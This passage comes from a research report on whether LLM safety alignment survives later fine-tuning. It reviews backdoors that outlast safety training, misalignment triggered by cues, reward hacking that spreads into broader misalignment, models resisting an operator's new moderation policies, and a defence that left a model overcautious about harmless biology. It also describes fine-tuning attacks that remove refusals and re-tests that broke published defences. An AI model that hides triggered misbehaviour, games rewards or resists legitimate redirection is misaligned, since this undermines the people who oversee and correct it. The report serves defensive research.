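| Llama-2-7B, conversation summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, 100 harmful examples | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
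| Llama-2-13B, conversation summaries | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, 100 harmful examples | 80.7 | 78.3 | 76.3 |

Less similar alignment data usually gave a safer model, and the gap reached 10.3 points for the larger model fine-tuned on conversation summaries. But some of that gap probably existed before the fine-tuning. Averaged over the four tasks, the larger models aligned with similar data started with 16.7% harmful answers, compared with 10.3% for those aligned with dissimilar data. The smaller models started almost level, at 7.0% and 6.7%, so their results better isolate the effect of similarity. They suggest that less similar data lowers the rate of harmful answers by 3 to 5 points after fine-tuning on harmless tasks, but doesn't help after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

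The amount of alignment data mattered more. A 7-billion-weight model aligned with all 7,700 available safety examples gave harmful answers 32.3% of the time after training on Alpaca, a lower rate than any of the models aligned with a selection of 5,000.

Similarity within the later data also seems to matter. Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca examples by their activations and drew 100 from a single group, all requests for lists. After training on these, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 56.3% of the time, compared with 40.7% after training on the 100 examples that an earlier method picked as most similar to openly harmful ones. So uniform data may do harm both in alignment training, by making refusals easier to undo, and in later training, by moving the model further in one direction.

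### Where the theories agree and conflict

All three theories explain how harmless data can weaken alignment, and they are partly compatible. A small alignment dataset can easily teach a model a narrow set of refusals, and a narrow behaviour could well depend on few directions in the weights. Similarity also fits in, because the kernel in Huang and colleagues' theory measures how strongly training on one text affects another, and texts that produce similar activations often have a strong effect on each other. Springer and colleagues argue that the damage doesn't follow similarity, but their evidence is mainly that tasks that look alike can have very different effects. Two texts can look alike and still push the weights in different directions.

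The theories disagree about where a model goes as its alignment fades. Elasticity predicts a return to its pretraining behaviour. The rebound formula has no term for pretraining. Its rebound force reaches zero at an alignment score of 0.2 when the aligned answer is one stock refusal and misaligned answers are spread over four tokens, and at 0.5 when both kinds of answer are spread over four tokens, whatever the pretrained model's score was. The curvature theory doesn't predict where the model ends up. Measurements by Bach and colleagues favour a partial return to pretraining behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that even models whose behaviour had returned to its starting point relearned their alignment faster than they first learned it, so the return is incomplete.

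The evidence also conflicts on whether more alignment training helps. Ji and colleagues found that models with more safe training ended up less safe after unsafe training. Hsiung and colleagues found the opposite, even when the later data was openly harmful. After training on 100 harmful examples, a 7-billion-weight model gave harmful answers 76.3% of the time if it had been aligned with 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples, and 66.7% of the time if it had been aligned with 5,000. The two groups used different kinds of alignment training, and Hsiung and colleagues mixed their safety examples into a large set of general instructions. An experiment that varied the amount and the variety of refusals separately could show which difference matters.

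Researchers have tested the broad trends more than the formulas behind them.

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Alignment loses fit about k times as fast as pretraining (elasticity) | No direct test in these studies |
| More pretraining strengthens rebound (elasticity) | Supported in TinyLlama |
| Uniform refusals disappear faster (rebound force) | Supported in two models, on the requests used in training |
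| Refusal is sensitive to few directions (curvature) | Supported, though the comparison with other abilities is limited |
| Damage grows with the fourth power of training time (curvature) | No direct test in these studies |

How quickly a model loses alignment would be a good way to tell the theories apart, because each implies a different curve. In Ji and colleagues' elasticity experiments, safety fell quickly and then levelled off. The rebound formula implies a slow start if the model is very well aligned, then a faster middle and a slow end. The curvature theory implies a slow start followed by a steep rise in damage. Ji and colleagues' results don't rule out these last two theories, because the experiments used unsafe training, which opposes alignment from the first step.

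A fairer test would train an aligned model on harmless data and record the probability of its refusals after every step, starting long before it begins to comply. On a log-log plot, early damage would follow a line with a slope of about 2 if the training path pointed towards the sensitive directions from the start, and about 4 if it had to bend towards them. With a slope of 2, a provider could prevent much of the early damage by correcting the first updates, but with a slope of 4 it would have to keep correcting updates throughout training.

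## Traces that remain after behaviour has changed

Fine-tuning can return a model's refusal rate to its level before alignment training without restoring the original model. Two models may refuse equally rarely, while one would need much less training to start refusing again. Training that makes a model misbehave could leave a similar trace, in which case a model that looks repaired might be easy to corrupt again.

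### Faster relearning

Huang and colleagues looked for such traces in a three-stage experiment. They trained a model towards some behaviour, trained it in the opposite direction until the behaviour had gone, and then repeated the original training. In the safety version, the first and third stages used safe answers to harmful requests, and the second used unsafe ones. In the misalignment version, they trained the model on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Two more versions used positive and negative film reviews.

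In every version, the longer the first stage lasted, the faster the model changed in the third. The researchers call this rehearsal priming. Their theory is that the first stage strengthens the driving force of the same data when it returns. The effect occurs with both good and bad behaviour, so a model that had been trained on bad advice for a long time went wrong again more quickly, even after good advice had corrected it.

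The comparison depends on where the third stage starts. If the second stage left a briefly aligned model refusing 20% of harmful requests and a thoroughly aligned one refusing 40%, the thoroughly aligned model would reach 80% sooner simply because it started closer. Huang and colleagues therefore started the third stage from the point in the second where the model's score had returned to its value before the first stage. They allowed the score to differ from that value by up to 0.5 percentage points for safety and film reviews, and 3 points for misalignment. The misalignment test had only 44 prompts, so a single answer moved that score by more than 2 points.

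Models with equal scores on the behavioural safety test still differed in other ways. At the matched points, the researchers measured the probability Gemma-2-2B gave to the safe answers from the first stage. A typical token in those answers had a probability of about 25% in the model that had never seen them, 32% after a first stage of 128 steps and 35% after 1,024 steps. All three repetitions gave nearly the same figures. The models trained on the safe answers had therefore kept part of what they had learned, and more of it after longer training. The trace left by training on bad advice was noisier, and in one of the three repetitions 1,024 steps left a smaller trace than 128.

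Measuring how much alignment has survived also requires a comparison with a model that was never aligned, as in the Larch example. Huang and colleagues' first stage is a partial substitute, since it began from the same score as the third stage and progressed more slowly. But by the third stage, the model has also seen many more harmful requests, and the safe answers used to train it again come from Qwen3-8B. It may be relearning familiar texts as much as recovering a disposition to refuse.

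A stricter control would be a model trained first on harmless answers written by Qwen3-8B and then given the same later training. If the previously aligned model still learned faster than this control, even from refusals in an unfamiliar style, the difference would measure the lasting effect of its alignment.

### Repair with a single example

*Safety at One Shot* reports the repair that has needed the least training data so far. The researchers used 100 harmful examples to stop several models from refusing, then trained each model for ten passes on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks answered with a two-sentence refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models went on to answer.

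| Model | Original | After harmful training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.0 |

GPT-4.1 was repaired with ten examples because that is the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. The repair hardly affected other skills. A Llama-3.1 model that had learned to write database queries from data mixed with harmful examples scored 97.3 on that task before the repair and 97.1 after.

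Pretrained models can already continue a refusal, so a single example might be enough to teach refusal from scratch. The return of refusals after one example therefore doesn't establish that the original refusals were still there and that the example uncovered them.

Some of the results fit this rival explanation better. Mistral ended up safer than it was before the attack, but uncovering its old refusals should only have returned it to about 23.6%. The amount of harmful training also made almost no difference to the repair. After 1,000 harmful examples, one refusal brought Mistral down to 17.0% and Llama-3.1 to zero. If the repair relied on a trace that harmful training weakens, ten times as much of that training should have made the repair harder, unless the weakening stops early.

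On the other hand, one example can't teach a model which requests to decline, yet the repaired models refused requests across 11 categories of harm and still solved mathematics problems. Even training on one refusal about malware cut Llama-2's harmful answers from 95.2% to 16.4%. The models must already have been able to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones, although they could have learned this in pretraining rather than from alignment.

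In another attack, the researchers trained models to begin with a refusal and then answer the harmful request anyway. Repair with one example also reduced Llama-3.1's rate of harmful answers in this case from 96.4% to zero, perhaps because the example showed the model ending its answer after the refusal. The repair therefore did more than restore an opening phrase.

One-example repair still needs to be tested on a model that can follow instructions but has never learned to refuse. If the same example made that model decline harmful requests and accept innocent ones that sound suspicious, one-example repair wouldn't be evidence for or against alignment surviving. Rehearsal priming is better evidence of a trace. A longer first stage made relearning faster, and ease of learning alone can't explain this because refusal is equally easy to learn however long the first stage lasted.

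### Backdoors that outlast safety training

Harmful behaviour can survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Dubiński and colleagues discuss, Hubinger and colleagues installed backdoors in models by training them to behave maliciously only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Under some conditions, the backdoors survived all three. The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove backdoors, but it did not show that ordinary training produces them, because the researchers had installed them on purpose.

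Other backdoors are much less durable. *Safety at One Shot* includes models trained on about 200 examples to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Further training on a single refusal, without the trigger, cut their harmful answers to triggered requests from 92.7% to zero for Llama-3.1 and from 92.7% to 10.6% for Qwen. Training on only 200 or so examples may have produced a weaker backdoor than those in *Sleeper Agents*, but nobody has compared the two directly.

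Later work found that behaviour can also persist when nobody deliberately installed it. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models acted as agents. The type of task acted as the trigger, rather than a special phrase.

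Backdoors may be hard to remove because they can work through parts of the model that also serve ordinary functions. Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied models with a backdoor that made them switch languages. The trigger acted largely through attention heads that normally help determine the output language, so there was no separate component to delete.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

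Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem in emergent misalignment. They took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest answers. After the full 10,000, the models gave misaligned answers to the eight usual questions about 0.1% of the time and did about as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness.

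The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the insecure-code data. Of the answers, 0.41% were misaligned, concentrated in two of the eight questions, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The researchers call misbehaviour that depends on such cues "conditional misalignment".

The remaining effect is very small, and its exact rate is uncertain because 0.41% of at most 2,400 answers is at most about ten. The pattern is better supported, because it also appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different set of benign examples. In DeepSeek, even about 43,000 benign examples did not eliminate it.

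Cues mattered far more when the researchers mixed the good and bad data in a single round of training. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model and share of insecure code | Usual questions | With the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

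Mixing bad examples with benign ones may have taught the models when to misbehave. All the bad examples involved code and the benign ones were ordinary conversation, so a model could fit both by associating bad behaviour with code. When the benign training came afterwards, the data no longer included insecure code to maintain that association, which could explain why so much less of it remained.

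The cue can also be an everyday topic. In another experiment, the training recipes contained poison only if they were for fish or seafood. A version of GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and never when the question left out the fishing.

Some cues would be very hard to guess. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples to make the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on GPT-4.1 with data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a prompt requested that format.

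When the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was added in training, most models almost never adopted unexpected characters in ordinary use. They nearly always did when the prompt included the instruction, and often did even when it told them never to. A tester would have little reason to try a prompt that forbids the behaviour.

Inoculation still has some use despite these findings. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning at Anthropic, where models learn from their own answers and write out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that both of these conditions help. In a different task, they trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong trivia answers under an inoculation instruction. When the instruction was present, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training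 answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

### Resistance to a legitimate operator

Earlier training can also hinder people who are entitled to change a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tested this at eBay with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model decided whether to remove or allow 500 health claims and 500 social media posts, first without a policy and then under a more permissive or a stricter one. The experiment tests how far an operator can redirect a trained model with instructions, although an instruction isn't a post-alignment manipulation.

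The paper counts a decision as a conflict if the model removed an item before receiving the permissive policy, or allowed one before receiving the strict policy. Alignment inertia is the share of these conflicts in which the model kept its original decision. It ranged from 20.0% for Mistral with the permissive health policy to 89.8% for Llama with the strict health policy.

The highest figure is misleading because keeping a decision was often correct. The strict health policy called for removing claims without clear mainstream support, but the count also includes claims that the paper labels as true and allowable. The next table covers only content for which the decision should have changed according to those labels, and gives the percentage of decisions that the models changed.

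| Content and required decision | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Partly true health claims, allow | 84.6 | 87.3 |
| Offensive posts, allow | 67.0 | 81.8 |
| False health claims, remove | 17.2 | 82.9 |
| Partly true health claims, remove | 16.1 | 63.6 |

Some inertia remains after this correction. Llama continued to allow more than four-fifths of the false health claims it had first allowed, though it may have failed to recognise them as false, which would indicate a lack of knowledge more than resistance. The offensive posts are clearer evidence, because the permissive policy explicitly required the models to allow crude and offensive language that did not dehumanise anyone, yet Llama continued to remove a third of these posts.

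Barreto and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with LoRA on examples of each policy, and reported more inertia than with instructions alone in six of eight conditions. At least part of this increase comes from the same counting problem. Under the strict policy for posts, the fine-tuned Llama changed its decision on only 5.1% of the harmless posts it had first allowed, compared with 37.4% with the instruction alone. The training examples labelled harmless posts as allowed, so the fine-tuned model was following the policy better, but they counted this as greater resistance.

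Neither experiment included a model without alignment training. The preferences that did resist change could therefore have come from pretraining.

### What a behavioural test can rule out

Behavioural tests are a good way to detect that a protection has failed, but they can't show that the alignment has been erased, so they give a poor estimate of how much training a repair would need.

A clean result is harder to interpret. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, its true rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.4%, but that limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a cue that sets off bad behaviour, a random sample of 800 prompts has about a 92% chance of containing no cue. Adding more ordinary questions is therefore an inefficient way to find a rare trigger, and agentic tests won't find a trigger such as a fishing trip unless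 they mention one.

Asking the model about itself may not help much either. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Vaugrante and colleagues (2026) in which misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, but the ratings fell again after realignment. Such ratings may follow current behaviour more closely than hidden tendencies. A model can also go on endorsing a principle it no longer follows.

Testing is much more effective when the tester knows what data the model was trained on. A developer who knows that a model once learned from insecure code can put safety questions into code templates, as Dubiński and colleagues did. The developer can also retrain a copy on a little of the old data and compare how quickly the misbehaviour returns with how quickly it appears in a model that had not seen that data before. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model without a record of its training can't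 run either test.

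## How durability is measured

A test after fine-tuning can show that a model has stopped refusing. To measure how durable its refusals were, a researcher also has to record how much training it took to remove them and check that the model was still capable afterwards.

### What a measurement consists of

The researcher first chooses an alignment effect to test, nearly always the refusal of harmful requests, and decides which changes to the model to allow. A model can withstand one kind of change but not another, so a claim of durability means little without a list of the changes it covers. The researcher also sets a training budget, which limits the amount of further training in steps, examples or tokens.

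A judge, usually another language model, gives the altered model's answers a harmfulness score. StrongREJECT, the score that appears most often below, runs from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and other answers score higher the more specific and convincing they are. The judge doesn't check whether harmful instructions would work, so researchers add a capability constraint, counting an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability.

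The last part is to run the same attack on an undefended copy of the model and compare the results. If the defended model reaches a harmfulness of only 0.2, either the defence is strong or the attack is weak. If the undefended copy reaches 0.8, that rules out a weak attack.

### Two quantities and a cost curve

Two quantities express durability in numbers. The first is the highest harmfulness that an attacker can reach within a budget *B*:

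H\*(B) = max H(a), over all a in A with cost(a) ≤ B and C(a) ≥ (1 − δ)C₀

The second is the smallest budget that reaches a given harmfulness *h*:

B\*(h) = min cost(a), over all a in A with H(a) ≥ h and C(a) ≥ (1 − δ)C₀

Here *a* is one manipulation from the allowed set A, and H(a) and C(a) are the model's harmfulness and capability after *a*. C₀ is the model's capability before the attack, and δ is the share of C₀ that the model may lose.

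Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model introduced at the start of this report, makes an ordinary version and a hardened one. Both score 60% on a test of general knowledge. A tester fine-tunes each on harmful examples and allows its score on that test to fall by up to 10% in relative terms, so it must stay at or above 54%.

| Steps | Ordinary: harmfulness | Ordinary: accuracy | Hardened: harmfulness | Hardened: accuracy |
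|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 50 | 0.62 | 59% | 0.06 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.78 | 58% | 0.15 | 59% |
| 200 | 0.84 | 56% | 0.48 | 57% |
| 400 | 0.88 | 51% | 0.76 | 55% |
| 800 | 0.90 | 45% | 0.85 | 50% |

The defence looks excellent with a budget of 100 steps, where H\* is 0.78 for the ordinary version and 0.15 for the hardened one, but nearly useless with 400 steps, where the figures are 0.84 and 0.76. (The 0.84 comes from step 200, because the ordinary version's later 0.88 doesn't count once its accuracy has fallen below 54%.) For a harmfulness of 0.7, B\* is 100 steps for the ordinary version and 400 for the hardened one, so among the points tested, hardening made the attack four times as long.

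A plot of H\* against the budget is a cost curve. It never falls as the budget grows, because an attacker doesn't have to use the whole budget. Reporting the whole curve is more informative than reporting a single point, since a developer could make the same defence look strong or weak by choosing the budget.

Now suppose a second tester changes the size of the gradient steps and brings the hardened version to a harmfulness of 0.75 in 80 steps, with 57% accuracy. B\* for a harmfulness of 0.7 drops from 400 to at most 80. The formulas cover every allowed manipulation, but a tester can only try some of them, so any real test gives a lower limit on H\* and an upper limit on B\*. Further testing can only make the model look less durable.

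### What a step costs

Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure attacks in tokens, steps, computation or effort, with no agreed standard. These units don't convert neatly. A hundred steps use 1,600 examples if each step processes 16, and 6,400 if each processes 64.

A step count can also make an attack seem more expensive than it is. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in one study of a fairly small model cost about $200, or 2 cents a step. At that price, removing refusals would cost $2 for the ordinary Larch and $8 for the hardened one. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that nobody knows how much the need to obtain harmful training data would hinder attackers.

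An attacker's step count should include failed attempts too. An attacker who needs 40 tries to find an attack that takes 100 steps has run up to 4,000 steps in total, but published counts usually cover only the successful run.

A more basic problem is that the number of fine-tuning steps can depend on how the developer writes the model's weights. Take a model whose output is the product of two weights, *u* and *v*. The output is 1 when both weights are 1, and also when *u* is 10 and *v* is 0.1. One small gradient step changes the output in proportion to u² + v², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The first step of fine-tuning therefore changes the second model's output about fifty times as much, even though the two models behaved identically before it.

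Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this happens in real language models. They used two versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. For one version, the developers had filtered certain hazardous biology texts out of the pretraining data. The researchers then trained both versions on questions about hazardous biology. The unfiltered version typically took 125 steps to answer 60% of its training questions correctly, and the filtered version took 150. When the researchers first rescaled some of the unfiltered version's attention weights in a way that left its answers unchanged, it took 225 steps, so it appeared more resistant than the filtered version.

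The experiments had only three repetitions per condition and used plain gradient descent. Most common optimisers adjust the step size for each weight and may respond differently to rescaling. Still, a difference of 25 or even 100 steps between two models may have nothing to do with what either has learned.

### TamperBench

The broadest comparison so far comes from Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, who put 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights through nine kinds of manipulation:

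- fine-tuning on harmless text, with all the weights or with LoRA
- fine-tuning on harmful examples, with all the weights or with LoRA
- fine-tuning on harmful examples translated into French
- three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which adds a jailbreak prompt to the harmful examples
- altering the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, without changing the weights

For every pair of model and fine-tuning method, a search program ran 40 trials of at most 1,024 steps each, using earlier results to pick the next settings. The researchers discarded trials that cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value. They kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. In the terms above, they estimated H\* for a budget of 1,024 steps with δ = 0.1. They tried only one setting for the manipulation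 of the prompt's representation because each run needed seven or eight times as much computing.

Every model, including five with defences designed to prevent this, scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one manipulation. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One kind of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, but its average score of 0.84 was only slightly above those of ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights (0.82) and harmful LoRA (0.81).

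Fine-tuning on harmless text raised harmfulness less, to an average of 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This figure probably overstates what an ordinary user would experience, because it comes from the most damaging settings the search found, and a company adapting a chatbot wouldn't look for those.

Qwen3-8B shows why the capability constraint matters. When Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful version of the model, regardless of capability, full fine-tuning cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Guessing would score about 10%, since each question has ten possible answers. Such a model may still answer harmful requests specifically and convincingly, but it is unlikely to get many of the details right. The 10% rule excludes any version of Qwen3-8B that scores below about 53%.

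The constraint is only an approximate check. The researchers used 560 questions to save computation, which leaves a margin of error of about 4 points on a score near 59%, so some trials close to the limit could have been misclassified. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for several other abilities. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, so did scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores did not correlate with changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, so a model that passes the constraint may still have lost some of the ability that would make it dangerous in biology.

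### Base models and post-trained models

Hossain and colleagues also compared post-trained models, which have had instruction and alignment training, with their base versions. If alignment training left durable resistance, the post-trained models should be less harmful than the base models after an attack. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores across the malicious manipulations, assigned by a judge model fine-tuned for this purpose.

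| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-training made the Qwen models less harmful after an attack but made the Llama models more harmful. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated refusal, specificity and convincingness separately, and its scores help to explain the difference. After the attacks, post-trained Qwen3-4B refused 15% of harmful requests, compared with 9% for its base version, and its harmful answers were slightly less specific and convincing. Both 8-billion-parameter Llama models refused 10%, but the post-trained one gave slightly better answers when it complied. Instruction training had probably made it more useful in general, and that usefulness survived the attack.

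Small models can also seem durable because they are less capable. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.76 for harmfulness with this judge and the base version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.84, although they refused at similar rates (12% and 10%). The smaller model's harmful answers were lower in quality. An overall harmfulness score therefore depends on both willingness and ability, so checking whether refusal survived requires looking at the refusal rate separately.

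These differences had the same direction under both judges, but the scores themselves differed. GPT-4o-mini gave the post-trained 8-billion-weight Llama an average of 0.85, and the fine-tuned judge gave it 0.76. That gap is larger than most differences between base and post-trained models in the table, so scores from studies with different judges are not comparable.

### Testing throughout an attack

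TamperBench reports the worst result within a budget, which hides how quickly each model got there. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish in the same state. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100. Their "tamper resistance integral" adds up the product of safety and capability over the run:

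TRI = ∫ S(t) × C(t) dt

S(t) is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong after *t* steps, and C(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests. Because the two are multiplied, a defence that makes a model safe by making it useless scores low. The published scores range from 0.145 to 0.358 and are evidently averages over the run.

Testing throughout the attack is a clear improvement, but this score can be the same for a model that guesses and one that is capable and dangerous. A model that guesses at four-option questions gets about 25% right on both kinds of test, so it scores 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. A dangerous model that gets 75% right on both scores 0.25 × 0.75, which is also about 0.19. Most of the eleven models had also never had their hazardous knowledge removed, so their scores partly reflect what they knew before the attack. Separate curves for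 harmfulness and capability would avoid both problems, though they wouldn't produce a simple ranking.

### How small changes overturned published results

Even a careful test can mislead if an attack succeeds only some of the time. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two defences that had seemed to work. Both push a model's internal response to harmful text towards random noise, so that an attacker can't easily train the model to use that text.

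In the original tests of the first defense, RepNoise, a defended Llama-2 model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Those tests always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues used the same model, settings and code, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

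The second defence, TAR, also trains the model against simulated attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented it as the first method to hold up under rigorous testing, and reported that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. One application was to stop a Llama-3 model from answering questions about biological weapons. The defended model got about 25% right on a four-option test, no better than guessing. Of three of the original attacks, two left accuracy near that level and one raised it to about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated each of these attacks five times, and the best run of each raised accuracy above 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy.

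The first researchers had run each attack too few times, though their results were not in error, since they were within the range of the new ones. An attacker can repeat an attack that fails, so a test with few runs can miss attacks that would eventually succeed. If an attack works in one run out of five, a single run will miss it 80% of the time and five runs will miss it about 33% of the time.

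Other small changes also made the attacks more reliable. Replacing the original training code with a widely used standard version helped against both defences, and a different learning-rate schedule helped against TAR. Qi and colleagues found that TAR made training unstable in the first few steps, and they suspect that this instability, more than any loss of knowledge, defeated the original attacks. If so, the defence would fail against anyone who kept the training stable.

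How the questions were formatted and graded affected the score even without an attack. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on plainly formatted questions, but over 45% when the questions were formatted as a normal chat and GPT-4o or a person graded its full answers. A later version didn't have this weakness, but it had become overcautious about harmless biology.

Qi and colleagues also object to reporting averages. The TAR paper gave the mean result over 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations of fine-tuning on the same data. Only two used LoRA, and both broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% accuracy and two bring it to 65%. The average is about 28%, barely better than guessing, but an attacker would choose one of the two that work.

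A test that uses only harmful data can't reveal whether harmless data would undo a defence. Harmless data undid much of both RepNoise and TAR. Fine-tuning on 100 examples with no harmful content largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered most of its accuracy on biological weapons after training on biology texts that its developers had meant it to retain. Neither dataset was supposed to contain the information the models seemed to have lost, so the models must have kept much of it.

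These re-tests covered two defences in models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and TAR did make some attacks harder. But Qi and colleagues used only fine-tuning attacks, which both defences were meant to withstand, so the failures can't be dismissed as out of scope.

### The gap between claims and independent tests

Across the field, defences seem to hold up less well when outside researchers test them. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers tested defences, the best resistance they confirmed was several hundred training steps, and ordinary methods often failed within dozens of steps.

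Part of this gap may come from the change of units, because 300 steps with 32 examples each already amount to 9,600 examples. That can't explain the gap for TAR. Its developers reported that it resisted 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues broke it in 1,000. A more likely reason is that people who design a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind while designing it. Independent testers also have more incentive to keep looking for an attack that works.

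Most widely used open-weight models come with no claim to check. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading developers rigorously evaluate their open-weight models after removing the safeguards. Meta, for example, generally published no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In its study of gpt-oss, the exception that Casper and colleagues identified, OpenAI assumed from the start that refusals would fail. It imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. OpenAI then acted as this attacker, mainly using reinforcement learning.

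Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests brought its refusal rate close to 0% while preserving its general abilities, which means H\* is very high for a large budget. OpenAI did not report the smallest budget that would have been enough, so the study gives no estimate of B\*.

Its main purpose was to measure what the model could do once it stopped refusing. For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on specialist data and improved its use of a web browser. On a test of long answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the altered model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests run with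 SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3.

Training for cyberattacks achieved very little. The original model had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Specialised training improved its score on professional hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error, and OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single attack without hints.

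OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from models that were already available, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. But it acknowledged that more data, better tools or further pretraining might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than the study found. It also warned that a series of releases could add a lot of risk in total, even if each one added little.

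The findings apply to the models of August 2025. Open-weight models have since become much better at cyberattacks, as GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox show, so a developer can't rely on these results for a current model. The method is still useful, and it measures how much an attacker would gain, which a refusal score can't.

### What the measures leave out

Nearly all these measurements concern refusal, so they would miss most of the damage to the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code, which became less honest but still refused harmful requests. The formulas would work just as well with a deception score in place of H, but these studies include no such curve. A harmfulness score also cannot detect latent traces that might make a model easier to repair.

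These tests are also only weakly linked to real-world harm. Judges rate how specific and convincing an answer is, and most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous ones. Results from different harmfulness tests don't match closely either. In TamperBench, the correlation between changes in StrongREJECT scores and changes in scores on three other safety tests ranged from 0.54 to 0.71.

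Most of the models were small. Hossain and colleagues ran a preliminary search on two larger ones, and harmful LoRA training brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-weight counterparts. Size evidently doesn't prevent these attacks, but it might change the number of steps they take. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* reports no rigorous study of how the resources an attack needs change with model size. The largest current models have over a hundred times as many weights as those in TamperBench.

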